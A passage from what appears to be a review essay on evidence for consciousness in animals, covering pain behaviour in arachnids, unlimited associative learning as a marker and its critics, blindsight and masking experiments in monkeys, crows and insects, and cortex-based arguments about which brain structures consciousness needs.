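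The evidence about spiders and scorpions is about as thin. Nobody has described harm receptors in arachnids, though these animals flee from heat and shocks and tend their wounds. Young spiders avoid ants after attacking one that resists dangerously. In a 2022 experiment, Clint Sergi put black widow spiders into webs they had made a week earlier, with a cricket already in place. About half the spiders searched the web before eating if its layout differed from that of the web they had lived in since, while almost all went straight to the cricket if the layout was the same. Sergi proposed this kind of distraction as a marker of subjective experience. The result is good evidence that spiders have expectations about their webs, but an unmet expectation could interrupt a spider's hunting without the spider being conscious of it.

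| Group | Found | Tested and not found | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishes | Rubbing and loss of appetite after acid, which painkillers reduce; long avoidance of lures; possible pessimism | No agreed failures, but sceptics dispute what the results mean | A test that separates felt from unfelt responses |
| Amphibians | Avoidance of harm; play-like behaviour in poison dart frogs | Emotional fever; learned avoidance of flavours | Almost everything else |
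| Reptiles | Emotional fever; learned avoidance of flavours; trade-offs; play-like behaviour | Little reported | Tests adapted from research on human consciousness |
| Crabs and their relatives | Trade-offs between shocks and shells; rubbing of injured legs | Relief from morphine in shore crabs | Many groups other than true crabs and hermit crabs |
| Cephalopods | Avoidance of places linked to injury; wound care in octopuses and cuttlefish | Wound care in squid | Controlled trade-offs; a full test of whether octopuses seek relief; almost all research on nautiluses |
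| Insects | Trade-offs, brief grooming, ball-rolling, optimism and taste reactions in bumblebees | Preference for morphine in injured honeybees | Most species other than bees and fruit flies |
| Arachnids | Wound care; learned avoidance of ants | Little reported | Harm receptors, trade-offs, play and mood |

*An entry under "found" means that researchers have observed the behaviour in at least one species of the group, not that the whole group shows it.*

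## Learning as a sign of consciousness

Many of the experiments on injury and reward depended on learning. The octopuses injected with acid, for example, learned to avoid a chamber they had preferred. Some learning is too simple to be good evidence of consciousness, since a rat's spinal cord can do it without the brain. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka argue that a more demanding kind, which they call unlimited associative learning (UAL), is a sign of at least minimal consciousness.

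### Simple conditioning

In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. A dog that hears a buzzer just before every meal starts to salivate at the sound. In operant conditioning, an animal learns the results of its own actions, for example that pressing a lever brings food. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) points out that animals learn from surprises. If the buzzer already predicts the meal perfectly and an experimenter adds a light, the dog learns little about the light, because the food is no longer unexpected.

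Some animals can learn only within narrow limits. The sea slug *Aplysia californica* can strengthen or weaken reflexes it already has, but it can't learn to respond to a stimulus that has never triggered a reflex. Bronfman and colleagues therefore don't count its learning as unlimited.

### Four things a bee would have to learn

The definition of UAL has changed. Bronfman and colleagues gave three requirements, and Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka gave five in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (2020). In *Consciousness* (2025), Jablonka and Ginsburg describe four kinds of learning and hold that an animal needs all four. An imaginary bee visiting artificial flowers can illustrate them.

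The first kind is learning about new compound stimuli, which are combinations of features. Suppose violet flowers with no scent contain bitter water, and so do white flowers that smell of lemon, but violet flowers that smell of lemon contain sugar. A bee that just added up what it knew about the colour and the scent would avoid the violet, lemon-scented flowers most of all, because both features are bad signs. To get the sugar, it has to learn about the combination as a whole. The combination must also be new, so that the bee can't rely on an inborn attraction or past experience.

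Second-order conditioning is learning from a signal that the animal also had to learn. Once a bee has learned to link a violet, lemon-scented flower with sugar, the experimenter shows it a striped card just before the flower and gives no sugar. If the bee later flies to the card, it must have learned to do so from the flower, since the card never came with food. By repeating this step, an animal can build long chains of associations.

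In trace conditioning, the signal is gone before the outcome arrives. The experimenter removes the flower and blows away its scent a few seconds before the sugar appears, so to connect the two, the bee must keep some trace of the flower in memory.

The bee must also be able to change how much it values something it has learned about. If the lemon-scented violet flowers start to contain bitter water and the unscented ones sugar, it should soon switch to the unscented ones. In a harder version, the experimenter leaves the flowers alone and makes the sugar less attractive, perhaps by making the bee ill after it drinks the same sugar somewhere else. The bee should then lose interest in the flowers where it used to find that sugar, even though it never became ill on one.

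The learning is "unlimited" in the sense that no animal could live long enough to form every association it is capable of forming. With only 20 colours, 20 scents and 20 shapes, there are 8,000 possible flowers. If any of these can come to predict any other, there are nearly 64 million possible associations.

Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka expect the components to occur together because they depend on similar abilities. For example, a bee comparing two patterns one after the other has to remember the first while it looks at the second, and trace conditioning requires the same kind of memory. They predict that the components will tend to develop together in young animals, occur in the same species, and be impaired together by brain damage. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats. Vertebrates also need the hippocampus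 for some learning about compound stimuli, which fits the prediction.

### Why they call it a transition marker

Ginsburg and Jablonka borrowed their method from research on the origin of life. Biologists don't agree on how to define life, but they largely agree on a list of abilities that together are enough for it, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single ability that requires all of them and chose unlimited heredity, the ability to produce descendants that vary in an open-ended way, as organisms with DNA do. Anything that evolved unlimited heredity must already have been alive, or have depended on living things, as viruses do.

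A transition marker is an ability that shows that a major evolutionary change is complete. Human language would be a transition marker for consciousness, but not a useful one, because few people doubt that consciousness is older than language. Ginsburg and Jablonka wanted a marker that many other animals might have. They listed features that various theories attribute to consciousness and argued that UAL requires all of them.

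| Feature | Why the bee would need it |
|---|---|
| Global accessibility: perception, memory and evaluation share information | To connect a colour, a scent and a reward |
| Binding: features combine into whole objects | To perceive one flower that is both violet and lemon-scented |
| Selective attention | To pick the flower out from its surroundings |
| Representation of the world and the body | To store what the flower was like |
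| Integration over time | To link the flower to sugar that arrives later |
| Flexible evaluation | To treat the flower as good one day and bad the next |
| Agency and a body | To choose where to fly |
| A distinction between self and other | To tell whether the view changed because the flower moved or because the bee did |

*The features are those in the 2020 paper. The bee examples illustrate its reasoning.*

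The global workspace theory emphasises the first feature, for example, and Merker's midbrain theory is closer to the last two. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka claim that an animal with all eight features is conscious, but not that a conscious animal needs every one. They hoped people who disagree about which features are necessary could accept this.

The marker therefore works in one direction only, so an animal that can't learn this way may still be conscious. Newborn babies can't yet do this kind of learning, but Ginsburg and Jablonka think they are conscious because they already have the type of brain that evolved to support it. The claim also covers only living things, since engineers might build a machine that learned this way without the other features.

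### Whether consciousness makes the learning possible

UAL could be a good marker of consciousness even if Huxley was right that consciousness has no effect on behaviour, because one kind of brain organisation might produce both the learning and the experience.

Bronfman and colleagues claim that an animal must consciously perceive a new compound stimulus to learn about it in this way. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (Birch, 2019), a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, describes the weaker possibility that consciousness only makes such learning faster or more reliable.

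Experiments on people can test the stronger claim. It would be false if people could do everything in the UAL package with stimuli they had not consciously perceived. The marker would also lose much of its support, because the processes that are supposed to be enough for experience would have handled the stimuli without producing any experience of them.

### Learning without awareness in people

Trace conditioning provides the best-known evidence that some learning needs awareness. In Clark and Squire's experiments, only people who noticed that a tone predicted a puff of air learned to blink before the puff. In 2000, Manns, Clark and Squire asked some people to predict the puff after each tone and others to predict their own blinks. Only those predicting the puff learned.

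Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, argues that attention explains both results, because predicting one's own blinks and watching a film both draw attention away from the link between the tone and the puff. People can attend to some things they don't consciously perceive, so the experiments are weaker evidence about awareness than they first appear.

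Other results suggest that trace conditioning doesn't need awareness. In 2012 Arzi and colleagues taught sleeping people to link tones with smells across a gap in time, and the sleepers then sniffed in response to the tones alone. They may still have experienced something, since people can have experiences while asleep. In 2014 Balderston and colleagues recorded rapid responses in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, during trace conditioning without awareness.

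The evidence about new compound stimuli also conflicts. In one masking experiment, people came to respond to angry faces they had not consciously seen, but not to flowers or mushrooms. Bronfman and colleagues suggest that an unseen image can activate an existing memory but can't create a new one.

A 2014 experiment by Lipp and colleagues counts against this suggestion. They kept people from becoming aware of pictures, some of them of wallabies, and gave an electric shock as each picture ended. People's skin eventually showed signs of fear as soon as the picture appeared. Few people are likely to have already feared wallabies. In 2018 Scott and colleagues reported that people could learn to link a spoken name with a picture of a profession, although they were aware of neither.

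| Part of UAL | Evidence that it needs awareness | Evidence that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| New compound stimuli | People did not learn about masked flowers or mushrooms | People learned about unseen wallabies, and linked names and professions without awareness |
| Second-order conditioning | No known test | No known test |
| Trace conditioning | People learned only when they noticed the link between tone and puff | Sleepers learned to link tones and smells |
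| Changing a learned value | When a rule changed, people adapted within 100 trials only if they consciously saw the arrowheads | No clear case |

*The second row reflects Birch's 2019 review.*

None of these experiments showed whether people can do all of UAL unconsciously. Lipp and colleagues gave the shock as soon as the picture ended, with no gap, and participants didn't have to use the picture to learn about anything else. Birch calls the link between UAL and consciousness promising but says nobody has tested it directly. Experimenters could test it by masking the striped card in a human version of the bee experiment, to find out whether people can learn about a card they don't see.

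### Which animals learn this way

According to Jablonka and Ginsburg, UAL is present in all vertebrates that researchers have tested, in some arthropods, and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. In these tests, experimenters looked for some of the components of UAL, or for related abilities. In their 2020 paper with Birch, Jablonka and Ginsburg acknowledge that nobody had tested any species for second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli. No species was therefore known to have passed or failed a test of all the components together.

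The evidence comes from separate experiments:

| Animals | New compound stimuli | Second-order conditioning | Trace conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats, rabbits, pigeons, goldfish | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybees | Yes, with colours and patterns | Yes, with smells | Probably, with smells |
| Fruit flies | Yes, with visual patterns | Yes, with smells | Yes, with visual signals |
| Pond snails | No known test | Yes, with simple tastes | No known test |

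Trace conditioning with smells is hard to interpret because some of the smell may linger until the reward arrives. This is less of a problem with visual signals. In 2022 Grover and colleagues reported that fruit flies could learn from visual signals across gaps of up to 20 seconds. This makes the case for fruit flies stronger than it was when Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka wrote.

Honeybees can learn new combinations of visual features and can do second-order conditioning with smells, but they might not be able to do both at once. Birch warns that the two abilities could depend on separate mechanisms, neither of which amounts to unlimited associative learning (UAL). People may be able to do some components of UAL unconsciously, so finding one component in a bee is much weaker evidence of consciousness than finding all of them together.

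Birch also thinks that Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, which attributed UAL to all vertebrates, exaggerated the evidence. The book counted navigation and learning about numbers and concepts as signs of UAL, although it's unclear how these abilities relate to UAL. Its definition of UAL also didn't include trace conditioning, so the survey behind the map used a shorter list of requirements than the current one.

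Biologists have named well over a million animal species, but Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka say only a few species of vertebrates, arthropods and molluscs have been studied enough to provide substantial data on learning. They suspect sea slugs, segmented worms and nematodes lack unlimited associative learning (UAL), but call this conclusion very tentative. Bronfman and colleagues thought some land snails might have UAL, because these snails can learn through second-order conditioning.

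*Consciousness in Jawless Fishes* compares UAL with the markers proposed by Feinberg and Mallatt, which include detailed sensory maps and learning from reward. Both approaches imply that all vertebrates, some arthropods and some cephalopods are conscious. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both approaches rely on signs of a complex brain that combines information from several senses, and so would probably pick out similar groups.

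### Whether the eight features are enough

The 2020 paper appeared with nine commentaries, several of which disputed that an animal with all eight features must be conscious. Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal, in *The Extra Ingredient*, argue that each feature can occur unconsciously. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, combines movement signals over time without our awareness, and the immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. They see no reason to think that combining features from rival theories would produce consciousness. In their view, a perception is conscious only if the animal is also aware of having it.

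In *The learning-consciousness connection*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) answered the complaint that the list of features is a jumble by sketching how they fit together. In their sketch, a central unit exchanges signals with units for perception, movement, memory and evaluation, much as in the global workspace theory. The sketch doesn't show that a brain organised in this way would have experiences.

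They also argued against the requirement that an animal be aware of its own perceptions. Suppose someone looks at a blue sky but thinks she is seeing a red one. If her experience is blue, the thought seems to have no effect on it. If her experience is red, thoughts determine what we experience, although people can see far more shades of colour than they have concepts for. This is a good objection to higher-order theories that require a thought about the perception, but some versions require only that the brain mark a perception as reliable.

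Masciari and Carruthers (2021) argue in *Perceptual awareness or phenomenal consciousness?* that the case for unlimited associative learning (UAL) as a sign of consciousness faces a dilemma. If UAL marks only a kind of awareness that psychologists can fully describe from the outside, the project is "worthy but dull", because it doesn't address whether animals have experiences. If UAL is supposed to show that animals have experiences, the argument assumes what it needs to prove. Everyone can agree that humans have all eight features and are conscious, but people disagree about how simple each feature can be before consciousness disappears.

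Birch and colleagues replied that we can set aside the parts of human thought that experience doesn't need. People who lost language to brain damage and later recovered it describe having been conscious throughout, and some people have no mental imagery. Taking away language, planning and imagery, they argued, leaves roughly the brain organisation that UAL requires. But each of these people lacks one ability and keeps the rest of a human brain, so their cases don't show that an animal without any of these abilities would be conscious.

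*Attention Explains the Transition to Unlimited Associative Learning Better Than Consciousness* (Montemayor, 2021) proposes that attention can account for UAL, and notes that attention can occur without experience. Birch and colleagues reply that attention alone doesn't explain how an animal combines new features into one object. They also say they have seen no evidence of anyone performing all the parts of UAL unconsciously, but this means little because nobody has done the experiment.

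Gottlieb later questioned whether UAL is as neutral between theories as its defenders hoped. He argues that trace conditioning is evidence of consciousness only if the global availability of information explains consciousness, or the reverse. Global workspace theory implies such a link, but on his reading most of its rivals don't. One of these rivals is recurrent processing theory, on which perception becomes conscious when signals return from later to earlier visual areas. His argument is a serious problem for the claim that consciousness makes the learning possible, but less serious for the use of UAL as a marker, because a reliable sign of consciousness doesn't have to explain it. A supporter of recurrent processing theory could accept that any animal capable of UAL has returning signals of the right kind.

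### Whether learning is the right place to look

Other commentators accepted much of the list but doubted that learning was the best way to find animals with these features. Elizabeth Irvine suggested looking for animals that represent themselves as acting in the space around them. David Rudrauf and Kenneth Williford stressed a three-dimensional perspective on the world. Birch and colleagues thought this gave too much weight to vision, since an animal that experienced only smell and touch could still be conscious.

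In *Learning and the biology of consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) agrees that the features linked to unlimited associative learning (UAL) matter in the evolution of consciousness, but he gives UAL itself a more limited role. He emphasises how a moving animal responds to events as they happen and distinguishes the effects of its own movement from changes with other causes. Birch and colleagues conceded that this might have mattered more than learning in early animal evolution, but held that an animal could use the same features for both. If Godfrey-Smith is right, a fast-moving animal with modest learning abilities could be a better candidate for consciousness than its performance in conditioning experiments suggests.

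Jon Mallatt wanted a bolder theory that would also exclude some animals. He proposed that an animal without internal maps of its body and surroundings is not a serious candidate for consciousness. Birch and colleagues declined to make this claim because they wanted a marker that people with different theories could accept. In their reply to *On plants and principles*, by Linson, Ponkshe and Calvo, they did say there is no evidence of unlimited associative learning (UAL) in plants.

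### The 2025 restatement

Jablonka and Ginsburg continue to defend the marker against critics in their 2025 paper. Walter Veit and Louis Irwin consider it too demanding, because an animal might need only a sense of self and feelings that evaluate its situation to be conscious. Jablonka and Ginsburg answer that such evaluation requires the whole set of abilities, since feelings are useful only in combination with the others. This is doubtful for the simplest cases, because feeling bad could plausibly help an animal leave a harmful place even if the animal couldn't learn about compound stimuli.

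Nicholas Humphrey thinks UAL isn't a demanding enough marker. He distinguishes intelligent information processing, which UAL might indicate, from experience, which he attributes only to some birds and mammals. He would look for signs such as imaginative play and an understanding of what others feel. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that UAL already requires the sense of self that Humphrey's theory depends on, and that these more elaborate abilities evolved later.

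They still list the results of the crucial experiments as predictions. Masking should prevent UAL in humans and other animals while leaving simpler learning intact. People with blindsight, who respond to objects in a part of their visual field where they report seeing nothing, should be unable to learn about those objects through UAL. As humans and other animals wake from anaesthesia, characteristic activity should appear in the brain regions that support UAL.

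The paper's main new idea is "mental selection", in which conscious choices by animals shape the evolution of other organisms. Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that this has happened and that the results of this selection are further evidence of consciousness. Stick insects resemble twigs in colour, shape and movement, presumably because predators noticed the less convincing ones. Male peacock spiders wave their legs and display bright flaps to females, which may eat a male that fails to excite them.

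These cases from the wild are good evidence that the predators and the female spiders can discriminate between complex patterns. They are evidence of consciousness only if this kind of discrimination requires it, which is disputed. A bird that could tell insects from twigs without experiencing anything would still eat the insects that looked least like twigs.

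## Experiments that separate conscious from unconscious perception

Some researchers present an animal with a stimulus in two ways, one that people consciously perceive and one that affects people without their noticing. They check whether the animal's behaviour or brain activity changes between the two as ours does. They make this comparison because watching a bird hunt stick insects for longer, for example, wouldn't settle whether it experiences anything.

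Marian Stamp Dawkins has suggested that animals may be like us when we do things unconsciously. If animals did everything that way, it would be surprising if their perception divided into two kinds at the same point as ours. These experiments can test for that division, which skilful behaviour alone can't reveal.

### Blindsight

People with damage to the primary visual cortex, where most visual signals enter the cortex, can lose all visual experience in part of their field of view. If experimenters make them guess, many can still point to a light in that area or tell which way it is moving, an ability called blindsight. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes how these people regard their correct answers as guesses.

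Research on blindsight began with monkeys. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Nicholas Humphrey recalls a rhesus monkey called Helen, whose primary visual cortex Larry Weiskrantz had surgically removed. A year later she seemed completely blind. But the operation had spared a much older route from the eyes to the midbrain, which frogs use to see. Humphrey played with Helen and gave her treats whenever she responded to something by sight. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple, and seven years later she could run around an arena, avoiding obstacles and picking up peanuts.

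Anyone watching Helen in the arena would have assumed she had ordinary vision. To find out whether other monkeys with this damage were like the human patients, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig had them touch a light when one appeared and make a different response, meaning "no light", on blank trials. *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* (1997) reports that all three monkeys tested gave the "no light" response to bright lights in the damaged part of their visual field. Yet monkeys with this damage can locate such lights when they have to choose between positions.

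Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, objected that the two tasks might differ in which stimuli were likely to reach consciousness. For example, only one task showed a large square on the screen for the "no light" response, and the square could have drawn the monkeys' attention away from the light.

Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, dealt with this by using identical targets in two tasks in the same session. They trained two macaques and then removed the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. In the first task, a target always appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. In the second, there was sometimes no target, and then the monkey had to keep its eyes still.

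A monkey that picks the right place 94% of the time presumably detects the target on about 88% of trials and guesses correctly on half of the rest. Yoshida and Isa used this reasoning to predict how often each monkey would find the target in the second task.

| Target | Monkey | Correct when a target always appeared | Predicted when it might not | Observed when it might not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
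| Bright, in the damaged half of the visual field | T | 94% | 88% | 51% |
| Bright, in the damaged half of the visual field | A | 92% | 85% | 58% |
| Faint, in the normal half | T | 83% | 67% | 70% |
| Faint, in the normal half | A | 91% | 82% | 84% |

*The last two columns cover only the trials on which a target did appear.*

In the affected half of their visual field, the monkeys often behaved as if there were no target, although they could nearly always locate one when they knew it was there. Faint targets in the normal half produced no such gap between detecting and locating, so the gap isn't just a result of targets being hard to see. It remained after Yoshida and Isa varied how often targets appeared, to allow for the monkeys' expectations.

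The monkeys kept still to earn juice, which is not the same as saying "I see nothing". But the injury seems to take away the same thing in monkeys and people, and to leave the same abilities. The simplest explanation is that an uninjured monkey has the visual experience that the patients lost. A sceptic could reply that the injury only takes away a monkey's ability to judge whether something is there.

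### Masked cues in macaques

Brain damage can disturb many things at once, so experiments on healthy animals are a useful check. *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which a reward was hidden in one of two treasure chests on a screen. A star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. The star was either plainly visible or shown for 17 or 33 milliseconds before another image masked it.

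The 36 people in the experiment easily learned to choose the chest opposite a visible star. When the star was masked, they reported not seeing it and chose the correct chest less than half the time, apparently because the unseen star drew them towards the wrong one. Rhesus macaques also learned to use the visible star, but with the masked one they were correct only 43.5% of the time and showed no sign of learning over hundreds of trials. Chance alone would produce a result like this about twice in ten thousand attempts.

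Performance below 50% is more informative than performance near chance. If masking had only weakened the information from the star, the monkeys should have scored at or slightly above chance. Instead, the masked star had the opposite effect.

In a second version, the monkeys had to look at a target that appeared on the side opposite a cue. They were faster after a long cue than with no cue, and slower after a very brief one.

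Hampton (2021), in *Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?*, replied that Ben-Haim and colleagues had not shown a strict double dissociation, which would require two manipulations with different effects on two kinds of behaviour. They had varied only the duration of the cue, in one kind of task. The results suggest two processes, an automatic pull towards a flash and a learned response that overrides it. But the learned response might need a stronger signal, whether or not the monkey experiences it.

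Hampton also asked why people would need consciousness just to look away from a star, when they can learn artificial grammars and complex movements without it. Until a theory explains this, we can't be sure that consciousness does the overriding in people, let alone in monkeys.

Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, calls the argument circular. We think the task separates conscious from unconscious perception because people say it does, but whether an animal that responds like a person also has similar experiences is the question we started with. The charge of circularity seems too strong. Using human reports to interpret an animal's behaviour is an inference from similar effects to similar causes. That inference is fairly good for macaques, because their visual systems are so like ours, but it would be much weaker for bees.

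*Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* points out that nobody can prove that a masked image was completely invisible, even to a person who reports seeing nothing. In monkey experiments, researchers have to assume that the durations that make a masked image invisible to humans also make it invisible to monkeys.

### Crows and faint squares

Another approach is to keep the stimulus the same and let perception vary. People sometimes see a very faint light and sometimes miss it. Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, used this approach with two carrion crows while recording from individual nerve cells.

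Each trial began with a dark screen. On half the trials a grey square then appeared for 0.3 seconds, at one of five brightnesses. The crows almost always detected the brightest squares and missed the faintest about half the time. After a further 2.5 seconds of darkness, a coloured square appeared. Red meant the crow had to nod if it had seen a grey square and keep still if it had not, and blue meant the reverse. The crow couldn't know which movement to make until the colour appeared, so nerve-cell activity before then couldn't be preparation for a particular movement.

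The recordings came from a part of the forebrain that seems to do a similar job to our prefrontal cortex. At first the activity mostly followed the brightness of the square, and later it mostly followed the crow's answer. Wagener and Nieder (*Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*) reanalysed the data from 480 cells. While the square was on the screen, 14% of the cells involved in the task (21 of 155) responded differently to equally faint squares depending on whether the crow would report seeing them. During the delay, 28% did (47 of 165).

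Güntürkün (2021) argues in *The conscious crow* that scientists should accept these patterns as signs of visual consciousness in crows because they accept similar ones in people and other primates.

The cells didn't predict the crows' answers very precisely. Given a typical cell's activity on two trials with equally faint squares, one that the crow reported and one that it missed, we could tell which was which about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Even this is partly because Wagener and Nieder chose cells whose activity differed between these two kinds of trial. The few trials on which the crows reported a square that wasn't there are a fairer check, because they weren't used to select the cells. The cells distinguished these from trials on which the crows correctly reported no square only about 55% of the time.

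Gutfreund's main objection is that the cells may track a decision. The crow has to classify what happened as "square" or "no square", and brains can make such classifications without conscious experience. Every animal that acts on uncertain information must have brain activity that varies with its choice, so treating this activity as a sign of consciousness would mean counting almost every animal as conscious.

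The crow also has to remember its decision during the delay, so the later activity could be a memory of the answer. Two findings from the reanalysis fit this explanation. Many cells were more active when the crow was going to report no square, and information about the answer increased again shortly before the crow needed it. The "no square" cells might still reflect an experience of a blank screen, but a stored answer would produce the same activity.

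Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, concede that several theories of consciousness can explain the results. They also describe an experiment in which pigeons watched flashing dots that could appear to move either up and down or from side to side. The birds' reports switched between the two, as people's do, although the display never changed.

One way to answer Gutfreund is to run experiments in which people don't have to report what they see. *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived and suppressed stimuli* describes an experiment that showed a different picture to each eye, such as a face and a taco. People usually see one picture at a time, switching back and forth between the two. Each picture contained a small spot that jumped around, and people's eyes followed the spot in the picture they were seeing. The researchers could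 tell from these eye movements which picture a person was seeing, with 93% accuracy on average.

They then used the method on two monkeys that had never learned to report what they saw. Because these monkeys had no trained answer to prepare or remember, differences in their brain activity are harder to attribute to a decision. Nobody seems to have done an equivalent experiment with crows, though it would be a better test than the one with faint squares.

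### How few animals have had such a test

Most of this evidence comes from primates, and the crow experiment used two birds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has successfully adapted the methods for separating conscious from unconscious vision to rodents, whose eyes and brains specialise in detecting movement in dim light. Nobody has repeated the crow experiment on reptiles other than birds either. Hardly anyone doubts that rats are conscious, so the lack of such a test for a species mostly reflects the limits of the methods and is little evidence that the species isn't conscious.

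For insects there is a proposal but no results. Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka (2026), in *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness*, note that unconscious vision in people with blindsight is inflexible and copes badly with context, combining the senses and recognising the same thing in different situations. Bees are good at such tasks. They can learn to choose displays by the number of items, whatever the items look like, and can recognise by touch an object they have learned by sight. Tamietto and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't assume a tiny brain rules out visual awareness.

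This conclusion is modest, but the comparison behind it is incomplete. Nobody has given people with blindsight the number task, so it is only a prediction that they would fail it. People with blindsight also fail to distinguish rectangles with different proportions, but nobody has tested bees on this. Combining the senses is also uncertain evidence of awareness. Birch describes one experiment in which lip movements no longer changed what people heard when they were unaware of the lips, but a later study suggested that people can link sights and sounds without being aware of either.

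In *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period*, Feinberg and Mallatt argue that unconscious vision is too brief and inflexible for an animal to survive on it alone. But the unconscious vision we know about comes from brains that normally see consciously and have been damaged or interfered with. If insects see only unconsciously, their unconscious vision might be much better, because natural selection would have had to make it good enough for everything they do.

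### Attention, surprise and sleep in insects

The review by Chittka and colleagues describes other ways insect brains might resemble ours when we are conscious, including attention. Honeybees can't learn to tell certain camouflaged shapes apart, even after long training. If they first learn the shapes without camouflage, they can pick out the camouflaged ones, much as people can once they know what to look for. When bees in a virtual-reality arena choose between two objects, activity in the visual part of the brain changes before they turn to one. These are good signs of selective attention, but people can attend to things they don't consciously perceive.

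Experiments on surprise could separate conscious from unconscious processing more directly. If someone hears three identical tones and then a different one, the brain responds to the odd tone, even in unconscious people. If the same four-tone pattern repeats many times, the odd tone becomes expected, and four identical tones become the surprise. The brain's response to this second kind of surprise seems to require awareness, because the listener has to keep track of the whole pattern. So far, researchers have tested fruit flies only for the first kind. Results from testing flies for the second would be easy to interpret compared with most results in this field.

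Sleep lets researchers compare whole states of the brain. Fruit flies alternate between quiet sleep and active sleep, in which parts of the brain show regular bursts of activity although the fly isn't moving. In people, most dreams occur in a stage of sleep when the brain is similarly active. Chittka and colleagues suggest that active sleep helps insects refine their expectations about the world, which would be useful whether or not insects dream. The match with human sleep is also imperfect. For example, smells presented during bees' deepest sleep strengthen their memories of the previous day, whereas in people dreaming sleep seems to be important for memory.

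In another experiment, honeybees could leave a difficult visual test instead of risking a bitter drink for a wrong answer. They left more often when the test was harder, which improved their success rate, and they did the same in a new task. The bees might have been judging their own certainty, or learned which displays tended to lead to the bitter drink. Chittka and colleagues accept that either explanation is possible, and say that none of the evidence they review is formal proof of consciousness.

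### What a full test would look like

A convincing experiment on bees would probably combine several of these designs. Suppose a bee faces two artificial flowers. A light flashes beside one, and the sugar is always in the other. With a long flash, the bee should learn to fly to the flower without the light. With a very short flash followed by a mask, a bee whose vision worked like a macaque's would tend to fly to the lit one. The experimenters would have to try many durations, because bees' eyes respond faster than ours, so a flash too short for us to see might be obvious to a bee.

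The experimenters could then use the same flashes for the masking test that Birch proposed. If the facilitation hypothesis is right, learning across a gap in time and adapting to a reversed rule should both fail at about the duration where the flash starts to mislead the bee. If they failed at different durations, the more likely explanation would be that some tasks need a stronger signal than others.

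The bee would also need a way to indicate that it had seen nothing, for example a third flower that contains sugar only on trials without a flash. As in Yoshida and Isa's experiment, the experimenters would have to use identical flashes in both tasks and vary how often they appeared. Tamietto and colleagues suggest letting bees bet on their choices, with a larger reward for being right and a penalty for being wrong. Bees that chose well but bet no more than when guessing would resemble people with blindsight. Tests with new colours and shapes would show whether the bees had only learned which displays to bet on.

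The same design could work for an octopus, with two doors and a crab behind one of them. If masking had as small an effect on octopuses as on macaques, an experiment would need about 460 masked trials for an 80% chance of detecting it, which would take more than six weeks at ten trials a day. Octopuses also allow a comparison that bees don't, because an octopus's arm can react to a touch without the brain. Experimenters could train an octopus to report touches and then check whether its arm responds to some that it never reports.

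If bees or octopuses passed all these tests, it would be hard to argue that they do everything unconsciously, though Gutfreund could still say that both kinds of perception are unconscious. A failure would be harder to interpret. If bees showed no division between two kinds of perception, they might have no experience, they might consciously perceive everything they respond to, or the mask might not have worked.

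## Which brain structures consciousness needs

Few species have taken a test that separates conscious from unconscious perception, so many researchers compare brains instead. They ask which parts of the human brain produce experience, and which other animals have those parts or something that does the same job.

Consciousness could be recent and rare or ancient and common, depending on which brain structures it needs. Only mammals have a six-layered cerebral cortex, the sheet of tissue that covers most of the human brain. If consciousness requires one, it probably began after the ancestors of mammals split from those of reptiles and birds. *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* dates that split to about 315 million years ago. If the midbrain is enough, all vertebrates could be conscious, and consciousness could be more than 500 million years old. If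 a brain with a different structure can do what the midbrain does, insects could be conscious too.

### The case for the cortex

Much of the evidence that human experience depends on the cortex comes from injuries. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (Key, Zalucki and Brown, 2021) notes that people go blind after damage to the primary visual cortex, and can lose colour vision after damage to areas further along the visual pathway. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex see flashes of light when researchers stimulate those later areas directly.

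In one experiment, researchers removed large parts of monkeys' frontal, temporal and parietal cortex but left the visual cortex intact. The monkeys went blind immediately and recovered some visual behaviour over the following months. When the researchers also removed the lower frontal cortex, the blindness was permanent. Seeing therefore seems to need much more of the cortex than the visual areas.

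In 2016 Brian Key argued that fish can't feel pain, on the principle that structure determines function. He thinks pain requires certain features of the human cortex, such as its layers and the dense connections between them, and fish lack these features. But a different structure might do the same job, just as fish take in oxygen with gills instead of lungs.

The 2021 paper partly avoids this objection by looking for a computation and not a particular brain region. It describes three levels of circuit that deal with a harmful stimulus such as heat:

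1. The first detects the heat and produces a response.
2. The second receives a copy of the input and predicts the first circuit's response. It compares its prediction with what happened and learns from the error.
3. The third predicts the output of the second, using information from the rest of the brain, and broadcasts its prediction widely.

Key and colleagues think an animal needs all three levels to feel pain, but that an animal with all three might still feel nothing. They conclude that fruit flies lack the necessary connections, though they accept that their model could be wrong and that knowledge of the fly's wiring could be incomplete.

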